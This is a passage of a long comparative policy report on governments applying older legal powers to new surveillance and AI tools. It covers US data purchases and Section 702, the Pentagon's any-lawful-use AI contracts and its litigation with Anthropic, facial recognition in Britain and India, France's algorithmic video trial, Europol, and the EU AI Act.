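In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act with bipartisan support. The bill would have barred federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. According to Scott, two later bills, the Government Surveillance Reform Act and the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act, would also stop agencies from using purchases to avoid a warrant.

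The Senate took up the issue again in March 2026 at a hearing on the FBI's purchases of location data. Senator Ron Wyden called the practice "an outrageous end run around the Fourth Amendment" and said AI made it particularly dangerous, according to Developments Today's *The Loophole at the Heart of American Surveillance*. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also urged Congress to act.

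Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act was about to expire, and many in Congress consider its renewal essential, so supporters of these bills hoped to attach their reforms to it. Section 702 is a separate power from buying data. It lets the government require US communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The government also collects messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and agencies claim the right to search them without a warrant.

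That did not happen in the spring. On 29 April the House voted 235–191 for a three-year extension, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026). Michigan Public's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) describes the changes as limited. Federal law enforcement would need attorneys' approval before targeted reviews of Americans' information and a written justification for each query, and misuse could carry up to five years in prison. The changes covered officials' use of Section 702 but not agencies' purchases of data.

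The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Senate declined to take up the House bill and that Congress instead extended the existing law by 45 days. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 198–218, and the law lapsed the next day. The main dispute was over Bill Pulte, the acting director of national intelligence, rather than data purchases. Democrats were refusing to renew the law until President Trump replaced him.

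Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the lapse. In March, the court that oversees it had approved new annual certifications that allow collection until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. The Foundation for American Innovation says that agencies cannot add new targets in the meantime. The lapse did not affect purchases of personal data, which had never depended on Section 702.

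In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, wants to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets. Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports Section 702, also wants to act before January, because he expects his party's new majority to pass "a very different 702". Wyden opposes a quick renewal without major reforms.

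Congress had not settled the matter by 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The paper reports that legislators disagree mainly about whether to use the defence bill and whether to require a warrant to search Americans' communications. They could resolve both disputes and still leave agencies free to buy Americans' location data.

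## United States: Pentagon contracts that allow any lawful use of AI models

The Pentagon buys AI models, as well as data, under purchasing powers older than the models. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. The clause lets the department use a model for anything the law does not forbid, so the limits on its use come from rules that mostly predate the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, insisted on two exceptions. The department then excluded the company under two laws against sabotage. A federal judge in California held that the department had misused one of the laws, while an appeals court in Washington upheld its use of the other.

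### How the Pentagon bought the models

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It was a prototype agreement, a type of contract allowed by 10 U.S.C. § 4022. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements of the same size that summer. All four companies develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time.

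Congress created the prototype power in the 1990s to help the military test new technology, including from companies that ordinary procurement rules would put off. A project must be directly relevant to making the forces more effective or improving their equipment. Usually, a company that is not a traditional defence contractor must play a significant part, or the private parties must share the cost. The department can order full production without a second competition if it chose the supplier by competition and the prototype succeeds. Most standard procurement rules do not apply, so the department and the supplier negotiate many of the terms themselves.

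Section 4022 suits frontier models well, because most suppliers are commercial firms and the military needed to find out what the models could do. But it only authorises the Pentagon to pay for and develop a prototype. An analyst who wants a model to search Americans' messages still needs authority under surveillance law, and a commander who wants one to select targets still needs authority to use force.

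Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, before the July agreement. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's usage policy for this work permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With these restrictions in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

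The restrictions were only contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or enforce the policy by technical means, so it depended on the department to keep its promise.

### What an any-lawful-use clause changes

Suppose an intelligence analyst has bought location data for a whole city and wants a model to identify who attended a series of protests. Anthropic's policy would probably have forbidden this as mass surveillance, even if no statute did. Under an any-lawful-use clause, the department's lawyers only have to decide whether the law forbids it. They could well approve the search, because the courts have not settled whether agencies need a warrant for data they buy, and Executive Order 12333 leaves agencies considerable discretion.

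The clause has an advantage for people who want stricter limits, because if Congress banned such searches, the ban would apply to every supplier's model at once, without anyone renegotiating a contract. But the executive branch sets some of the limits in its own policies, and can relax those without asking Congress or the supplier.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

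Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare mainly because it did not think Claude was reliable enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, it argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

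Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, worried about depending on a company that might object in the middle of an operation. He said Anthropic had stated at a December meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei later confirmed to the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

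On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei and his colleagues that their concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If they refused, he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

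Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Anthropic received two formal letters on 4 March, each citing a different statute, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk*. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

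### The statutes against sabotage

One letter relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which dates from 2010, when Congress was worried that global supply chains had exposed military computer systems to attack. The section lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The department's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence, terrorists or other hostile elements.

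The other letter relied on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The statute's definition of supply chain risk is similar but broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product for purposes that include denying or disrupting its operation.

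Congress required challenges under the 2018 Act to be filed directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on 9 March.

### The injunction and Judge Lin's ruling

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the section 3252 designation and the president's order to agencies while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) quotes her as rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that disagreement could make an American company a potential saboteur. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, which docketed the appeal on 2 April.

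Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She held that section 3252 concerns covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. The department had argued that such a hostile supplier might poison a future version of its model. But it offered no evidence that Anthropic was likely to do so, and by then it had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models. Michael had originally warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but the company turned out to be unable to access or alter a model once the department had deployed it.

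The department had also failed to follow the statute's procedure. Section 3252 requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth declared that no such measures were available, but the record contained no discussion of any. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company.

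Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. The supporting memo was dated 2 March, the first business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. The government also later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in sensitive work, which would be odd if it feared sabotage. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic.

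Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his authority, and she noted that the department could stop using Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means. Her ruling therefore does not prevent the department from insisting on an any-lawful-use clause. It only restricts how the department may treat a company that refuses.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the appeals

The Washington case, by contrast, went against Anthropic from the start. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of AI during an active military conflict, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

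On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains each version of Claude and so influences what it will refuse to do. The majority considered this enough to "manipulate" the product and "deny" some of its functions, even with good intentions. Anthropic's inability to alter a deployed model did not help its case, because the department would need new versions.

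Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the Act covers intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She did not think Congress meant it to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar argument in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns of uncertainty for other contractors.

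The majority has some support in the text, because the 2018 Act does not contain the word "adversary" and extracting data does not necessarily involve malice. But the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, which every AI developer does to its own product. The definition would then exclude hardly anyone, and the real limit would be the secretary's judgement about which suppliers are a risk. Henderson pointed out that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. That risk gives the department a strong means of obtaining any-lawful-use clauses.

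The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law, so the two rulings on the statutes can both stand. The courts conflict more directly on motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. The appeals court also held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic had later responded to the evidence and the secretary had rejected its arguments.

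On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

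The designation under the 2018 Act remains in force until a court decides otherwise. The department may in any case have finished replacing Claude. A government lawyer said the department intended to finish by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

### Who should set the limits

The department's best argument is that an elected government answers to voters for how it uses force and a software company does not. If every supplier could add its own exclusions, officers might have to check several contracts before using a system that combined several models. They might also have to act before they could resolve a disagreement with a supplier about what "mass surveillance" means. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief on the department's side, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise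 the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because this makes operations uncertain.

Officials also argued that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, which would make Anthropic's exclusion unnecessary. Some kinds are illegal, such as wiretapping people in the United States for intelligence purposes without the required court orders. It is much less clear that the analyst with a city's location data would break any statute by buying and searching the records. If the law already forbade everything Anthropic wanted to exclude, the exclusion would have made little difference to what the department could do. The department could answer that, even if it had no plans for such surveillance, it objected to a supplier having any say in what the words meant.

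Anthropic's case is strongest on reliability, because a manufacturer knows its product's weaknesses and may reasonably refuse to sell it for a use it considers unsafe. The company's claim about gaps in the law is also convincing, because existing law has few rules on analysing purchased data. Although the government is elected, Congress had not voted to authorise the disputed uses, and Hegseth based his demand on his own memorandum.

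A contract is still a poor way to fill those gaps. It binds only one company's customers, and the people under surveillance usually have no right to enforce it. Anthropic could not see whether the department was complying. Once the department found suppliers with fewer objections, Anthropic's exclusions did not protect people whose data it analysed with another supplier's model. A statute would avoid these problems, but Congress would have to agree on one.

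### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic. The contract language OpenAI published lets the department use the company's models "for all lawful purposes". The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and intelligence work involving private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, surveillance statutes and Executive Order 12333.

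These terms resemble Anthropic's exclusions but work differently. Anthropic's policy would have prohibited lethal autonomous warfare even if the department's rules allowed it. OpenAI's weapons clause applies only where another rule requires human control, so its protection could shrink if the department changed its policy.

After criticism, OpenAI announced additional language in early March. It states that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It also says the department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This promise is more substantial because it covers purchased data, which the law may not restrict. But the word "intentionally" could allow analysts to collect Americans' data while looking for somebody else. The restriction also begins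 with "consistent with applicable laws", which leaves room to argue that it adds nothing to those laws.

OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. These measures might let it detect or block some uses that a contract alone would not. In an internal memo, Amodei, whose company had lost the work OpenAI had just won, dismissed the reported safety arrangements as "safety theater". The published extracts are too short to show how much control OpenAI has.

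xAI had also accepted an all-lawful-use standard for classified work. Google's classified agreement, according to press reports in April, permits any lawful government purpose. It reportedly states that the model should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. If those reports are accurate, Google put the same concerns in writing without the right that the department most objected to.

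### The rules that fill in "lawful"

The most important rule for weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the department first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. A commander who decides where and when to activate a weapon may be exercising enough judgement, even if the software picks the targets.

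The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts some systems, including certain defensive weapons that an operator supervises, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. A weapon that passed the reviews could comply with the directive and still fall within Anthropic's exclusion. The reviews require realistic testing, so they partly address the company's concern about reliability.

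Congress has added some oversight through the annual defence acts. The fiscal year 2024 act requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 act requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither provision requires Congress to approve a change before it takes effect.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 of June 2026 sets the current policy for national security uses of AI more generally. It replaced a Biden-era framework that banned some uses outright, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or removing human control over a decision to use nuclear weapons. Constitutional rights still apply, but lawyers no longer have an explicit list that could help them interpret "lawful". The new memorandum's general duty to respect civil liberties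 and privacy law gives them less guidance.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for civilian agencies, proposed a similar standard contract clause under which AI suppliers would license their systems for any lawful government purpose. The statutes that govern a welfare or immigration agency's work would then set the limits on its use of AI, and Congress passed many of those statutes decades before language models were available to buy.

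## How the authorities, courts and legislatures compare

Germany's is the only one of the eight cases in which a legislature has written a law for the new system. Officials in Britain, India and the United States still rely on older authority, as those in Australia did until the scheme ended. The table shows the position in early December 2026. The German row covers Hesse, the first state to buy the software.

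| Case | Older authority | New capability | First use | First court ruling | First specific law | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Common-law police power | Live facial recognition | By December 2017 | September 2019 | None | In use; government plans a bill |
| Germany (Hesse) | General police rules on stored data | Joint analysis of separate police databases | 2017 | February 2023 | 2018 | In use under an amended law, now under challenge |
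| India (Delhi) | Court order about missing children | Facial recognition | 2018 | None on legality | None on scanning | In use; Supreme Court case pending |
| US street face scans | Border biometrics laws; 1952 power to question | Face searches by phone | Mid-2025 | November 2026, on standing only | None | In use; plaintiffs may file again |
| Australia | Social security law | Automated income averaging | 2015 | November 2019 | None | Ended; refunds and compensation |
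| US Medicare | 2010 power to test payment models | AI-assisted review of treatment requests | January 2026 | None | None | Running in six states |
| US data purchases | Purchasing powers | Bulk location data, now searchable with language models | By 2024 | None on purchases | None | Continuing |
| US Pentagon | Prototype contracts from the 1990s | Frontier models | 2024 | March 2026, on excluding a supplier | None on permitted uses | Suppliers accept broad terms; Anthropic is seeking a rehearing |

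Only three of the cases have led to a court ruling on whether the practice itself was lawful. The ruling came just under two years after first use in Britain, about four years after in Australia and between five and six years after in Hesse. Delhi Police have used facial recognition for more than eight years without such a ruling. Hesse's parliament passed a law on the police software about a year after the police bought it, while British police have scanned crowds for about nine years without a specific law on the practice.

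These gaps are a poor guide to government AI in general, because the table includes only cases that somebody disputed. It leaves out agencies that used an old power without objection and legislatures that passed a law before anyone bought the software. Rulings on ordinary tools probably take longer, since nobody sues over most such tools. Three of the five cases without a ruling on legality began in 2024 or later, so the courts have had little time to decide them.

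The delay still matters because agencies come to depend on what they are already doing. The German judges struck down Hamburg's unused power at once but let Hesse keep a similar one for another seven months, partly because its police relied on it regularly. Courts may therefore treat an agency that starts early more leniently than one that waits for a ruling.

### The reasons officials gave

Officials in most of the cases said the software did an old task faster. That is true of checking a passenger against an identity card, but not of comparing everyone on a high street with a long watchlist. The argument also fails for Robodebt, because the software skipped the enquiries that staff used to make before resorting to an average.

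Some agencies also pointed out that they already held the data. This argument is stronger for a database than for face matching. To recognise a face in a crowd, police need a stored picture and a new one, and a law that lets them keep the stored picture does not automatically let them take and analyse the new one. India's 2022 identification law and Britain's regulations on immigration photographs both have this limit. Even where an agency holds all the data it needs, as in Hesse, purpose limitation still applies. The police there could not show why they had collected each record.

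The claim that buying data is not a search has mattered only in the United States, and no court has directly tested it. It answers a Fourth Amendment objection but few others. A German court would still ask what the police did with the data afterwards, and the Pentagon's power to buy prototypes does not determine what officers may do with an AI model.

Several agencies have acted as if a trial needs less legal authority than a permanent system, as Bavaria did when it tested its police software on real records. But people whose data an agency uses in a trial are in much the same position as people whose data it uses later. The argument for requiring less authority is strongest for Medicare, because Congress expressly granted a power to test and set conditions for what follows a test. The argument is also stronger if a bad result can end the trial. In Delhi, the police expanded their use of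 the software well beyond the search for missing children, despite its poor results in that search.

Nearly every agency that uses such software also says that a human makes the decision. Human review can help a lot, as the Medicare figures from Texas suggest, but it can also fail, as it did when London officers stopped Shaun Thompson. Review addresses accuracy, but an officer who rejects a false match does not settle whether the agency had the authority to scan the people who walked past.

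### What the courts asked for

English courts accepted that the police had the power, then asked whether the rules on using it were clear enough. The Metropolitan Police could satisfy the courts by writing a more detailed policy. This approach lets police respond quickly to a defeat in court, but leaves them to decide most of the detail in the rules.

The German Federal Constitutional Court set much stricter requirements. The legislature itself must limit the data and the methods, and the conditions become stricter as the software becomes more intrusive. India's Supreme Court set out a similar principle in *Puttaswamy*, that the state needs a law before it restricts privacy, but the court has not yet applied this principle to facial recognition.

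France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, issued the strictest ruling. In *Municipality of Nice* (2026), it held on 30 January that permission to film does not include permission to analyse the pictures systematically by algorithm. The city of Nice wanted to run software on the street cameras outside its schools to spot illegally parked cars during opening hours and alert the municipal police. A traffic warden could do the same job from the pavement, and the French security code lists detecting traffic offences among the permitted purposes of street cameras. But the code does not mention algorithms, and the court explains in its summary that this omission cannot be read as authorising them.

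In France, the argument that software only does an old task faster failed even though the facts strongly favoured it. The English judge in the *Malone* telephone-tapping case had reached the opposite conclusion, that the police could tap telephones because no law forbade it. The French rule is easier to predict, and an agency cannot avoid it by writing a better policy. But it is also blunt, because a town now needs new legislation before it can use a camera to find badly parked cars automatically.

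American judges have mostly relied on the wording of particular statutes. Judge Lin read the 2010 law on supply chain risk narrowly and ruled against the Pentagon. Australia's *Amato* case also depended on what existing law required, although the government consented to the orders. Courts can stop an unlawful practice this way without addressing new technology, but the agency may have another statute to rely on. The Pentagon did, and the D.C. Circuit read that statute broadly.

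Courts have not ruled on the main question in the remaining disputes, for reasons that have little to do with whether the agency was right. Illinois and Chicago could not show a sufficient stake in future face scans. Section 1115A bars courts from reviewing much of what the Medicare agency decides about its tests. People rarely find out that an agency has bought their location data, and defendants rarely find out that the police first identified them through an undisclosed face search. Practices that people can see, such as a camera van with a sign next to it, are therefore the easiest to challenge, even if secret ones affect people more.

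How claimants frame a case also limits what they can win. The London judges did not have to decide whether the deployments were necessary, and the German court left open what safeguards self-learning systems need, because the claimants in each case had not raised those points directly. Officials who cite such rulings as general approval of a technology overstate what the judges decided.

### France: a trial with a moving end date

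France's parliament authorised police cameras in public places in a security law of January 1995, according to a report by the Assemblée nationale, its lower house. Software that could interpret the pictures came later, some of it without public debate. In November 2023 the investigative outlet Disclose reported that the national police had secretly used software from BriefCam, an Israeli company, since 2015, and that it could recognise faces. Cornet and Baudry (2024), in *Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police*, examined the allegations for the government. The data protection authority, CNIL (2024), checked separately and found that the police had not analysed live pictures. It accepted that investigators may analyse recordings if they follow the code of criminal procedure and declare the software.

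CNIL had already set out its view of live analysis in July 2022, after a public consultation described in *CNIL's position on "smart" cameras in public spaces*. It thinks police uses need a specific law because article 34 of the constitution reserves the basic guarantees of public liberties for parliament. Without such a law, for example, a town may not use its street cameras to detect illegally dumped rubbish, according to CNIL's *Synthèse des références juridiques applicables* (2024). A metro operator, by contrast, may count passengers to show which trains are least full, provided the results are anonymous and nobody uses them to take immediate action. The right to object is also hard to apply in practice to police uses, because cameras cannot exclude people who have opted out.

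France enacted a specific law on 19 May 2023, in time for the Paris Olympics. The law allowed a trial at sporting, cultural and recreational events that were particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. The software could look for eight things:

- abandoned objects;
- weapons;
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way;
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area;
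- a person on the ground;
- crowd movements;
- overcrowding;
- fires.

The law banned facial recognition and any automated link with other personal data. An alert could not by itself justify a decision about anyone. The prefect, the state's local representative, had to approve each deployment for a limited time and area, and operators had to send CNIL an impact assessment beforehand. The trial was due to end on 31 March 2025.

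The French law was far more careful than the one Hesse passed in 2018, but its safeguards worked less well in practice than intended. France's rights ombudsman, quoted in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, pointed to an order for the Paris Games that the authorities signed on 25 July 2024 for use the next day, which left almost no time to ask a judge to suspend it.

A review by the Senate, the upper house, found the trial's results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. The police, the transport operators and the city of Cannes all praised the technology. According to *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, which campaigns against the technology, the independent evaluation committee had no fundamental objection to the trial's design on civil liberties grounds but criticised the software's effectiveness and usefulness.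 The Senate's finding is reasonable given the thin evidence, but the same reasoning supports another extension every time the results are inconclusive.

The first attempt to extend the trial failed on procedure. Legislators had attached the extension to a transport security bill, and on 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck it out as unrelated to that bill (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). Legislators later passed a law extending the trial to the end of 2027, giving the 2030 Winter Olympics as the reason. Article 50 of Ripost, a broad security law, then moved the date to 2030. Parliament adopted Ripost in July 2026, and the Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026). The trial was meant to last less than two years but can now run until more than seven and a half years after the original law.

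The 2026 law also permits the software around buildings and places open to the public that face a particular risk, where previously it was allowed only at events. Each authorisation can last three months, and the prefect can renew it for as long as the threat continues. La Quadrature du Net concludes that surveillance could become almost permanent. The government said in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale that the extension strictly preserves the trial's purposes. Both can be accurate, because the purpose is still to prevent terrorism and serious harm, but the list of places has grown. Green and left-wing deputies tried to keep the 2027 date, arguing in another amendment that no evaluation had convincingly shown the software to be effective. They lost the vote. The legislatures that represent people scanned in London and Chicago have not held one.

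### Europol: permission after the fact

National police forces sent Europol, the European Union's police agency, large datasets that included data on people with no established link to any crime. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, investigated and found that Europol had broken its governing regulation, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS)* (2023). On 3 January 2022 the supervisor ordered Europol to delete such data within a fixed time limit.

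The EU's legislators were already revising the regulation, and the new version took effect on 28 June, less than six months after the order. It let member states retroactively authorise Europol to process the large datasets they had shared, as Wahl's *General Court* explains. eucrim's *EDPS Action for Annulment against Parts of New Europol Regulation* describes this as a choice to legalise the past processing and override the supervisor's order.

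Legislators are entitled to disagree with a watchdog about what the law should allow, and a regulation is a more democratic source of authority than an agency's own reading of its powers. But retroactive permission is harder to defend than the French trial, because the people in the datasets could not have known about a rule that did not exist when Europol received their data. Retroactive permission also gives other agencies a reason to continue when a regulator objects, in the hope that legislators will authorize their conduct later.

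The supervisor sued, and on 6 September 2023 the EU's General Court dismissed the case because the new provisions did not directly affect the supervisor's legal position. Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona, an adviser to the higher EU court, argued in May 2025 that the supervisor does have a right to sue (Riehle, in *AG*). As in Illinois, the dispute over who could sue came before any ruling on the substance.

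Hesse, France and Europol all ended up with specific laws that let the practice continue, and Britain's planned statute would also support wider use. Demanding legislation is therefore unlikely to stop a technology that the police want, but it can keep out the most intrusive features, at least at first, as it did in France.

### What the EU AI Act requires

EU law now requires a national law before police may identify people in public places in real time by their faces or other biometrics. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 bans police from doing this, with three groups of exceptions. Police may use the technology to search for missing people and for specific victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking. They may use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry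 a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Police can use the exceptions only if their member state has set detailed rules in national law on how police apply for permission and who supervises them. Those rules may allow less than the Act does. A court or an independent authority must also approve each use in advance. In an urgent case police can begin first, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if they are refused they must stop and delete the results.

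Britain is outside the EU, and its practice would be hard to fit into the AI Act's rules. Senior officers in London approve their own force's deployments, and a watchlist for a crime hotspot can cover five broad categories of people. Under the Act, police would need approval from a judge or an independent authority, a national law permitting the use, and a target who fits one of the exceptions.

The Act leaves much to national law. Its ban does not cover searches of recorded footage, which have separate and looser rules, or software that looks for parked cars and abandoned bags. Nice argued that its system was not "high-risk" under the Act, but the Conseil d'État replied that even if that was correct, French law still had to authorise the system. A low risk category in the AI Act therefore does not give an agency the legal power to use a system.

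### Whether the legislature must act first

Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University, has made the fullest case for requiring legislation before surveillance begins. In *Democratic Policing*, Friedman and Ponomarenko (2015) argue that police are the least regulated part of the executive, even though they use force and conduct surveillance. In *Lawless Surveillance*, Friedman (2022) applies this argument to the mass collection of data about people who are not under suspicion. American police may generally collect such data unless a legislature forbids it, and Friedman wants to require legislative authorization first.

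In a later essay, Friedman proposes conditions rather than a ban, and he derives them from what courts already demand when government collects personal information in other settings. A statute must authorise the collection, which must serve a legitimate purpose and gather no more than necessary. The government must also control access to the data, and people must be able to go to court. Friedman and Citron (2024) add transparency and efficacy. The street face scans would fail several of these conditions, including the requirement that a statute authorise them.

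Friedman's proposal is attractive because it changes who suffers when a legislature does nothing. At the moment, the agency can carry on using the tool if legislators don't act. Under Friedman's rule, the agency would have to persuade them that it needs the tool, and it is much better placed to do that than people who do not know that it holds their data.

Critics doubt that the resulting laws would be good. *Policing in a Democracy Without Privacy*, a response to Friedman's work, predicts that rules written in advance will be harder to draft than he hopes and that he will not like the ones he gets. The European examples partly support this. Hesse's parliament wrote into law what its police were already doing, and the Europol regulation excused what had already happened. But even a weak statute gives judges and voters something specific to object to. The German court could strike down Hesse's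 law because there was a text to examine, and Hesse's police had been more restrained than that text required.

Calo and Citron (2021) argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that legislatures give agencies power largely because agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly to particular cases. An agency that hands its decisions to software with neither quality weakens the case for giving it that power. Robodebt illustrates this well, because experienced officers had known when an average was misleading, but the software did not detect this. Calo and Citron still want agencies to use modern technology, but would have them adopt tools that strengthen the reasons for trusting them with power.

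Coglianese, who directs a programme on regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks algorithms promise more accurate decisions and might follow democratic instructions more faithfully than officials do. His main worry is a loss of empathy. Jake Stone and Brent Mittelstadt make a deeper objection, according to a summary by MINT Lab. They argue that much writing on automated decisions confuses legitimacy with qualities such as accuracy, expertise or fairness, and they base legitimacy instead on consent, public reason and democratic authorisation. On that view, a perfectly accurate version of Mobile Fortify would still need a law authorising it. This seems right, so an agency cannot establish its authority by publishing an error rate.

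The best defence of using old statutes comes from environmental law. In *Old Statutes, New Problems*, Freeman and Spence (2014) examine how the US Environmental Protection Agency applied the Clean Air Act to climate change. They note that a polarised Congress rarely updates its laws, so agencies have to fit them to problems the drafters did not have in mind. If agencies refused, new problems would get no response. A review in Jotwell calls Freeman and Spence's account of the technique "quite sympathetic". In *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks?*, Wallach (2013) finds that courts are also more sympathetic where Congress has shown that it cannot legislate, but warns that the old wording often fits the new problem badly.

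Congress has struggled to legislate here, as the stalled bills on data purchases show, but the climate example differs from most of the eight cases. When the Environmental Protection Agency regulates car makers, it publishes a rule, and the companies have the money and the standing to challenge it at once. DHS justified its face-scanning app in an internal document, and the app affects pedestrians rather than companies. Freeman and Spence's argument is therefore more persuasive when an agency adapts its powers in public and the parties affected can challenge it. Medicare's experiment is the closest of the eight to the climate example, since the agency published a notice and doctors' groups objected before the experiment began.

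Another problem with relying on gridlock is that old grants of power can outlive the support they once had, a point on which Pierce (2020) agrees with the scholars Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker. Pierce adds that presidents now use broad delegations in ways Congress never considered and would not support today, and his examples include a trade law from 1962 and an emergencies law from 1976. If Congress could not pass the old power again, its failure to repeal it is weak evidence of what legislators or voters now want.

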